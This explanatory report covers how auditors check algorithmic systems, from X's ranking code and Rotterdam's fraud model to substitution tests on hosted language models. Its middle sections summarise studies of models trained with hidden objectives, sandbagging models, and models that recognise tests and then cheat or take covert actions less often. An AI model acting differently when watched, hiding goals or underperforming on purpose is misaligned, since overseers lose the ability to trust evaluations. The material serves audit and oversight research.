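Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the release included code for training the ranking models but not the models themselves or the data behind them. Outsiders therefore could not use it to work out why Twitter had recommended a particular post to a particular person. Narayanan also says data matters more than code here, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

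Narayanan thought the ranking formula was the most important thing Twitter revealed, but the code did not include the formula's weights, which Twitter published separately. Engineers choose these weights, unlike the learned weights inside a model. The formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action a viewer might take, such as liking or replying to a post, by a weight for that action, then adds up the results. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, while post B has chances of 60% and 1%. If a like counts as 1, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.04 = 1.18 and B scores 0.60 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.87, so A ranks higher. If a reply counted only 10 times as much as a like, A would score 0.50 and B 0.70, so B would rank higher. Someone who had the code and the predicted probabilities, but not the weights, could not tell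 which post would rank higher.

The code did settle some smaller questions. It showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 to 4, though Narayanan warns that this does not mean 2 to 4 times as many people saw them. Solomon Messing also used the code to check a rumour that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine. He concluded in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, published by the New York University research centre CSMaP, that the reports were wrong. That removes the evidence for the rumour, although a model that Twitter did not release could still have ranked such posts low.

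X expanded the release in 2025. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) systematically examined its roughly 615,000 lines, tracing each decision back from the finished timeline until they reached something the release did not contain. They found 13 such gaps. For example, all 30 ranking weights default to zero and X did not publish the real ones, so the formula as released would give every post the same score. X had also begun using its language model, Grok, to label posts, for example as spam or low quality. The filters that act on some of these labels are public, but Grok's instructions and the label definitions are not.

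Bekavac and Mayer also checked whether each piece of code could run. X had left old components in the 2025 release, including the 2023 multipliers for paying subscribers. The current pipeline no longer reached that code, so anyone who only searched the release could have wrongly reported that the multipliers were in use. The ranking model still receives an author's verification status as an input, but the code does not show whether this raises or lowers a post's score.

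X has released more since then. In January 2026 it published a new architecture built on Grok's technology, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the weights, the model's parameters and the training data were still missing. In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run, with a small pre-trained model. In August it published ranking weights, which lowered the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). That study reconstructed the 2023 pipeline and tested the new weights in it, which shows that researchers can use partial disclosure to run experiments, although the reconstruction is only a surrogate for X's system.

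To reproduce one person's feed, an outsider would also need the production model, the person's history on the site and the posts available at that moment. Even then, the published code might differ from the code X actually runs. X's owner, Elon Musk, acknowledged this problem in July 2026 when he promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the two match, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

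### In Rotterdam, reporters had the model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients by estimated risk of fraud, until the city suspended it in 2021. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model file and its training data. With the model file, the reporters could test pairs of invented recipients who differed in only one trait, such as sex or command of Dutch. They reported that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

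Nobody could run the same test on X's ranking model with the 2025 release. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers ask X for the scores of matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. Until someone obtains those scores, outsiders can say that verification enters the ranking but not how it affects it.

A model file also has limits. In a learned model, the effect of one attribute often depends on the others, so a change that raises one person's score may barely affect another's. Changing one attribute at a time can also produce combinations that few real people have. Rotterdam's model file doesn't record whom investigators visited or what happened to those people. It also wouldn't, on its own, show the filters and other steps around the model, which X's code does show for its ranking model despite having gaps.

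The table sets out how far source code helps with the questions an auditor is likely to ask.

| Question asked | Does source code help? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program contain a particular rule or exception? | Yes, often decisively | A check that the running system reaches that part of the code |
| Does the system use nationality? | Yes, for direct use; not for proxies | The model and data on how other inputs relate to nationality |
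| How much does one attribute change a learned score? | Very little | The model file, or permission to run test cases |
| Does the program fail in rare situations? | Yes, but readers miss many faults | Tests of unusual cases and independent recalculation |
| Why did this person get this result? | Partly | The exact inputs, model version, settings and any random values |
| Is the published program the one in use? | No | Evidence from the running system |
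| Are people in one group worse off as a result? | Very little | Records of decisions and of what happened afterwards |

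## When an auditor needs to see inside the system

Rotterdam's model file let reporters run any test they could think of. Few owners will hand over a model file, so an auditor who asks for one should be able to explain what it would add. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures this for three kinds of audit. Seeing inside the model added little to one and was essential to another. The paper also measures how well additional test queries or computing power can make up for limited access.

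### Measuring what access is worth

The researchers first choose a quantity an auditor might want to know, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. They then train a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor, to estimate that quantity from what the auditor could see. They train the probe on examples where they know the right answer and test it on new ones.

Next, they vary three resources:

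- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe sees only the model's final output. It then gets the raw score behind that output, and after that the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries the auditor can make or, for language models, the number of recorded exchanges available.
- **Compute.** The researchers measure this by the number of adjustable values in the probe.

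They train probes for every combination of the three and keep the best score for each. Finally, they draw lines through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line connects "little access, many queries" with "more access, few queries", an auditor can trade access for queries and vice versa. If extra access leaves the score unchanged, the auditor has no reason to demand it.

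For numerical estimates, the score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimate and the truth. If two models have gaps of 0.06 and 0.10 and the auditor estimates 0.09 and 0.08, the errors are 0.03 and 0.02 and the MAE is 0.025. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply is a lie, the researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The share of correct verdicts also depends on the suspicion score at which the auditor calls a reply a lie, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of verdicts are correct.

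### Three audits with different needs

To study fairness gaps, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each classifier took five numbers, one of which marked group membership, and gave a yes-or-no answer. To produce a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. The probe had to estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

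More queries reduced the MAE by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor can estimate it from those outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

Access mattered far more for catching falsified answers, where a dishonest developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers made the fakes hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. When the probe had only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show which input produced it.

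On average, the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and so retains information about which input the model really processed. Adding queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers let the developer pick the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence, the raw score alone exposed nearly every fake. Those inputs lie close to the model's decision boundary, so the falsified scores fell close to the cut-off. In the benefit office, they would cluster around 0.7. The researchers did not test a developer who also invents the internal signals. An auditor who can run the model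 herself avoids this problem because she can recompute the answer.

The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city". Instructions that the probe does not see tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly judged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

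| What the probe had | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, with word probabilities but no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped the probe more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore work poorly for another.

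The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by picking the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question about weapons, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse on new kinds of lie when they were trained on more transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive. If so, some of the advantage of hidden layers comes from the design of the test, and an auditor should expect them to help less in detecting lies that the model was not instructed to tell.

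The fairness and falsification results come from very small classifiers and synthetic data, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to a real benefit system. All the scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. An auditor can't draw these contour lines for a secret system, because that requires every level of access and the right answers. She has to judge instead which of the three tasks most resembles her question.

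### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that nobody can try every input. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would move the output, and follow those changes towards a failure instead of guessing. Another reason is that an auditor with only black-box access can't examine a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter has blocked the answer. An auditor who can retrain the model can look for hidden knowledge, since a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training.

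An auditor may want to know whether a language model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With only black-box access, the auditor can do no more than collect conversations and look for flattery. White-box access lets the auditor train a classifier to tell from the model's internal signals whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations nobody has tested. This is stronger evidence than a list of passed tests, although the classifier may fail simply because it is a poor one.

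In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. An auditor can query the system as often as she likes without understanding how it works, and the owner takes less risk than with deeper access. They also argued that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is their weakest argument, because it fails if the owner falsifies answers or the system behaves differently when tested. Otherwise the two positions are compatible. Sarah Cen also co-wrote the 2026 study, which supports black-box audits with its fairness results and Casper and colleagues with its falsification results.

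### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what to look for. Three found the objective, and the team that failed could only query the model. This suggests that auditors benefit from more than query access, but only one team was limited to queries. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which of the two made the difference.

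*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, had different results. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or habitually inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

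The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied prompts, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models and made results worse with others. For example, the agent detected hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a tool that picks out recognisable concepts in a model's activations, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using each of two black-box tools.

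Internal access may still be useful, since the agent often failed to act on good evidence and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. Some of the "black-box" tools also need controls that ordinary users may not have, such as the ability to write the beginning of the model's reply. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, similarly found that auditors with internal access could not reliably identify models trained to underperform on tests.

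### Models that recognise a test

The strongest recent argument for deeper access is that some language models can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within months.

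A model's ability to recognise a test matters to auditors if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment on OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers deleted passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box auditor could not have run this experiment because it involved editing the model's reasoning.

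Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model found signs of test recognition in the internal signals 6.5% of the time when the model had not mentioned it. The model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to get a model's full reasoning, its activations and the ability to retrain it. Apollo also thinks outsiders should be able to suppress test recognition inside a model if the company can. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from these changes, but the o3 experiment is good evidence for at least some of them.

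Later models make the problem more pressing. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's white-box review found that the model's recognition that it was being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5. The company did not say how much this changed the results, so readers don't know how far to discount them.

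Auditors can detect some of this from outside. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. But an outsider may find it much harder to convince a model that it isn't being tested, so the 34% could still be lower than the rate in real use.

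None of this applies to a model that turns a few facts about a housing claim into a score, because such a model cannot distinguish a test claim from a real one. The program around it or the office's staff could still treat test claims differently.

### Access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what an auditor needs into access to the model, information about it and time. Information includes details of the training data, how the company has set up the system for users, its internal test results and its safeguards. They combine the three aspects into levels:

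| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training | Standing instructions to the model, topics excluded from training | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Also word probabilities and retraining on the auditor's own data | Also a detailed description of the company's own tests | At least 20 |
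| AL3 | Also full access to activations | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 |

The levels are useful for comparing audits, but definitions vary here too. Charnock and colleagues class basic retraining as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box.

The 20-day figure comes from an EU code of practice for AI developers, and auditors often get less. Two outside evaluators had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices after a hacking incident in 2026. With so little time, auditors can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. They may also get little use from extra documents if they don't have time to read them.

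Charnock and colleagues say that the three aspects generally cannot substitute for one another. For example, even an auditor who has all the training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, through queries. Goyal and colleagues found more room for trade-offs, but also found that no number of queries could expose falsified answers when the auditor saw only predictions. Before accepting a substitute, a regulator negotiating with a company should therefore establish that it works for the question at hand.

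### What deeper access costs

Owners have legitimate reasons to limit access. An auditor might leak the weights, share what she learned with a competitor, or have her computer hacked. Even limited access can expose a model's internals. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out the internal dimensions of commercial language models. A small scoring model may be even easier to copy. If the benefit office's score were a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, the formula would have 21 unknown numbers, and an auditor who saw exact scores could calculate them all from 21 well-chosen trial claims.

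Refusing to share the weights therefore does not guarantee secrecy. Casper and colleagues add that an owner could safely share a small part of the weights, whereas certain products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests under "de facto white-box" access, where auditors cannot copy the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data. For unrestricted access, an auditor could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

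Privacy is a separate problem, because the people in the training data have not agreed to an audit. In the benefit case, the data would include old fraud investigations, some of them into innocent people. An auditor who wants to know whether past investigators singled out migrants needs those records, but she doesn't need names, and she could analyse the records without taking a copy.

Supervising auditors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these burdens with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. They may be right about large AI companies, but a small vendor with one valuable model has more to lose from a leak and fewer people to prevent it.

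### Matching access to the question

Before asking for more access, an auditor should try to think of a way the claim she is checking could be false even if everything she can already see stayed the same. If she finds one, she should ask for whatever would reveal it. Otherwise, she is better off asking for more cases. Similarly, the EU AI Act generally requires regulators to try other methods before they demand source code.

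The journalist suspects that the office refers migrants more often than other claimants. Any such gap would appear in the full set of decisions, so the weights would add almost nothing.

The claimant wants to know whether the model gave her 0.74. If she trusts the office to run the model honestly, it only needs to rerun her claim with the same inputs and model version and show her the score. If she suspects the office would report a score from another file, a rerun under its control proves little. An independent expert would have to run the model, though the claimant would not need to see the weights herself.

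The regulator's question, whether the model uses nationality in any way, is the hardest. Source code and paired tests can reveal direct use but not proxies such as address history, so the regulator should ask to run the model on real claims and examine its internal signals. If a well-designed classifier can't recover nationality from those signals, the model is probably not using a proxy for it. If the classifier can, that may only mean that some addresses are more common among migrants. The regulator would then have to change the address information inside the model and check whether the scores change. She would also need the vendor's training data to find out why the model learned to treat those addresses as suspicious.

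## Checking that the system examined is the system in use

The regulator's findings from running the benefit office's model apply to the copy she received. The claimant's 0.74 came from the program running when the office processed that claim. The two may differ because the vendor has updated the model since the audit, someone has swapped in a cheaper one, or the system behaves differently during a test. Unless the auditor checks that they match, an accurate report on the copy may not describe the system now deciding claims.

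### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Before a new car goes on sale, regulators in the United States and Europe measure its emissions on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile. One American city test, for example, lasts 1,877 seconds and simulates an 11.04-mile drive. Because the conditions are public, any laboratory can repeat a measurement and every manufacturer faces the same test, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly what the test will involve.

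Volkswagen's engine software used readings such as time and distance travelled to infer whether the car was being tested. When it detected no test, it disabled some emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Reducing nitrogen oxides tends to produce more soot. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, the cars' soot filters could last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the standard required 120,000, so Volkswagen had a reason to limit the soot reaching them.

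Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test indefinitely without noticing that Volkswagen's cars emitted more on the road. Outsiders found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and International Business Times credits staff at the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, with exposing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

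High emissions on the road could still have had an innocent cause, such as hills or cold weather. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained the mechanism, using the engine software itself and technical documents that car enthusiasts had been trading. The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computer, had written the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it by setting certain values for its cars. Someone who read Bosch's code without those values could not have told which cars used it. The researchers then used a program they had written to search 926 versions of the engine software for the same mechanism, and found potential cases in 406 of them, spanning eight years. Co-author Kirill Levchenko concluded in UC San Diego's announcement of the study that dynamometer testing was no longer enough.

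### Matching a slot machine to its certified program

Gambling regulators have a simple way to check that a slot machine runs the software they approved: comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), a white paper from the testing laboratory GLI, describes the procedure. The laboratory computes a hash of the program it certifies, and an inspector later computes the hash of the program on the casino floor. If the two match, the inspector can be confident that the programs are the same.

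The Washington State Gambling Commission's *EagleCheck and manufacturer signature list downloads* page offers a tool that compares the files on a machine with those the commission approved. Under South Dakota's *S.D. Admin. R. 20:18:17:02*, a slot machine that fails its own check must stop, log the error with the time and date, and stay out of use until someone has fixed the problem and every file passes. SLI Compliance's *Voting Systems vs. Slot Machines* (2018) describes a similar arrangement for US voting software, where the Election Assistance Commission shares the list of certified hashes on request.

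The choice of function affects how well a check detects deliberate changes. Training slides from the US National Indian Gaming Commission, NIGC (2017), list a 16-bit check value among the ways to verify a system. It can catch accidental damage, but with only 65,536 possible values it offers little protection against deliberate changes. Researchers have produced pairs of different files that share a hash under MD5 and SHA-1, two older functions that Washington's tool still supports. Nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256, which Queensland's gambling regulator, OLGR, names as its current standard in *Hash Algorithms*.

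A hash check would have revealed that New York's crime laboratory had changed its DNA software after the validation study, but not what the change did. A matching hash also doesn't show that the certified program was any good.

The benefit office's auditor could use the same method if the model ran on the office's own server. She would record the hash of the model file during the audit and have someone compare it each month with the hash of the file in use. She would need separate checks on the inputs, the 0.7 threshold and any other settings stored outside that file.

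If the model runs on the vendor's server, the office only sends in a claim and gets back a score, and no inspector can read the program from the machine. The vendor could supply the hash of the certified file, but that would show only that the vendor has the file, not that it used it to score the claim. An auditor with her own copy of the certified model can instead rerun some claims and compare the scores. Because this model always gives the same score to the same inputs, a single mismatch proves that something has changed.

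Checking that two systems give identical outputs fails for large language models. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness switched off so that each model should always choose its most likely next word. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of differences in hardware and software. An auditor therefore has to test whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

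### Statistical tests for hosted language models

Many companies run openly released language models, such as Meta's Llama, for customers who pay by the word. A company can cut its costs by quantising a model (storing its weights with less precision) or by sending some requests to a smaller model, and customers see only the text that comes back.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test for such changes. The auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asks the service to continue each one, ten times on average. She does the same with the reference weights, the ones the developer published. She then measures the similarity of two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the service and the reference is:

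distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two reference continuations agree at 12 positions on average, two service continuations agree at 16, and a reference continuation and a service continuation agree at 10. The distance is 12 + 16 − 2 × 10 = 8. If the service ran the reference model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

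To find out what distances chance alone would produce, the auditor can pool the two sets, split them at random into two new ones and recalculate the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 20 of the random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the p-value is 0.02, and she can reject, at the usual 5% level, the idea that the original sets come from the same source.

In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test typically caught a quantised or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). A watermarked model favours certain words so that its owner can later recognise the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular company's version of one of four Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Some endpoints were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been. Gao's co-author Percy Liang co-founded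 Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that none of the companies knew about the work before publication.

A flag shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The company may have quantised the model, added an instruction, or implemented a setting incorrectly.

Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker. On quantised versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was often close to 5%, no better than the false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' median also covers watermarking and more severe quantisation, which may explain part of the difference. The test worked better on larger models, but not when the quantised model supplied only 20% of the answers. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell quantised from original models by their text, but these were right about half the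 time, no better than guessing. Comparing word probabilities worked better, but many services don't provide them.

### Newer tests and their error rates

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of commercial models, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the test. For example, endpoints that two resellers sold as GPT-5 gave answers more like those of GLM-4, a small open model, than those of GPT-5.

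An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still perform poorly. On questions from a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprinting tool identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three.

Zhang and colleagues also measured error rates on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was answering. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If an auditor runs this second test on 100 endpoints, 10 of which use a substitute, she can expect to catch about eight substitutes and wrongly flag about four honest endpoints. About a third of her accusations would then be false, so she should repeat the test with fresh samples before naming anyone.

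Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made testing much cheaper by asking questions with only a few possible answers. A language model asked to pick a number or a colour at random picks some options more often than others, and these options vary from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and checks whether the answers have the same frequencies as those from the official service. This doesn't require the weights, so it also works on proprietary models. In trials with four claimed models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

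These trials compared honest service with complete replacement of the model. The test also raised alarms when the reseller served the right model but changed its settings. With DeepSeek's model, changes such as an instruction to answer in lower case set off an alarm at least 99% of the time. An auditor who finds a discrepancy should therefore ask about settings before alleging substitution.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both this problem and partial substitution. The auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate changes to settings tend to shift these scores across the whole batch, so she first corrects for any general shift. She then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with the counts from her own copy of the model under a range of ordinary settings.

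With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, API-TAIL wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that answered 10% of requests. Two older tests, Gao and colleagues' and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing at that level of substitution once the researchers adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But with the settings that ordinary users have, API-TAIL never detected one company's previous release of the same model at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

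### Watching for changes after the audit

Auditors can also compare a service's current outputs with its past ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next words. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for shifts that were large compared with an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. They had contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

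Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with published weights. The company that runs such a model can still alter what customers receive, though customers may think of the model as fixed because anyone can download and keep the weights.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model from its text output alone. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on a large marketplace also provided word probabilities. The method searches for prompts where two possible next words are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model can make one of them much more likely, so that the service nearly always returns that word. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the company's public change log confirmed that it had redirected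 requests to a different model.

Some changes are accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that gave customers worse answers. The faults went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The tests differ in what the auditor needs, how well they work and what they cost. The yearly costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

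| Test | What the auditor needs | Accuracy in trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the reference weights | Median power of 77.4%, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Miao and colleagues | Access to the official service | Over 99.5% correct for four models, against complete replacement | $0.003–0.048 per audit |
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, with up to 6.9% false alarms | Under $0.16 per audit |
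| Chauvin and colleagues, word probabilities | Earlier results from the same service | AUROC of 0.92 for small changes | $0.14 a year |
| Chauvin and colleagues, text only | Earlier results from the same service | AUROC of 0.90 for small changes | $2.20 a year |

The monitoring methods detect changes but can't show whether they matter. An alarm could mean that the benefit office's vendor fixed a spelling mistake in a form or that it retrained the whole model. Because monitoring costs less than an audit, an auditor could use it to decide when to repeat the audit.

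### When the audited party can prepare its answers

All of these tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. That may be false if the audited party can recognise her queries or knows in advance what she will ask. A black-box auditor has only inputs and outputs to analyse, so if a compliant system would have produced the same outputs for those inputs, no analysis can show that the system people use is not compliant.

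Asking for reasons doesn't remove this limit. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service with a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason and gives a different one. The person turned away can't check the stated reason against the real one, and they prove that the same is true of a user who receives single explanations from a remote system. The benefit office might tell the claimant that her rent was the deciding factor, and that explanation could fit her case even if the model had relied on nationality.

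Auditors can partly check that they are examining the system in use by making unannounced queries that resemble ordinary use, spread over time and without the auditor's name on them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* says that any such test must be accurate, use few queries and be robust to dishonest providers, and notes that specially constructed queries are easier to recognise. Unannounced queries are harder to arrange for a benefit system, where nobody can lawfully submit an invented claim without the office's agreement.

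For the benefit office, a better option is for the auditor to collect results from real claimants, much as the road tests measured cars in ordinary driving. The auditor could ask a random sample of claimants for their scores and the details on file, then rerun those claims on the certified model. If the office had used another version for 5% of claims, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. The auditor would detect the other version only if it scored at least one of those sampled claims differently from the certified model.

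An auditor who already knows some of the right answers may also be able to detect manipulation. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée and colleagues, 2025) examines when this can work in a fairness audit. For example, the benefit office's auditor might have several hundred old claims that investigators had thoroughly resolved. If the system suddenly appeared to treat migrants and others alike but misjudged many of these claims, she would have reason to doubt that she was seeing the real system. She must decide how many errors count as suspicious, since the real system would make some too. Bourrée and colleagues offer a method for setting that threshold, and call for continuous or adaptive audits because a single check may not be enough. The auditor's knowledge is likely to protect her less if the audited party has it too.

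Evidence from inside the system can give auditors more assurance that the system they examine is the one in use. Internal signals make falsified answers easier to spot, and hardware attestation can tie an answer to a particular program. Both require the owner's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

A successful identity test might not satisfy the claimant. If the auditor checks 200 claims and finds that the certified model produced all 200 scores, the claimant must still trust the office that the model produced her score of 0.74, unless her claim was one of those checked.

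## Proving facts about a secret system with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The benefit office could attach to every score a proof that the certified model produced it, without showing anyone the weights. This could settle the claimant's doubt about her score of 0.74. Kroll and colleagues proposed methods of this kind in 2016 as an alternative to disclosing source code. These methods start from a simple device called a commitment.

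### How a commitment works

Suppose the office wants to fix its 0.7 threshold today but keep it secret, so that fraudsters can't adjust their answers to stay below it. It could publish a hash of the threshold, but anyone could hash 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99 and see which result matched. The office therefore joins the threshold to a long random number and publishes a hash of the two together:

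commitment = hash(threshold, random number)

A 256-bit random number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. To open the commitment later, the office reveals the threshold and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the commitment.

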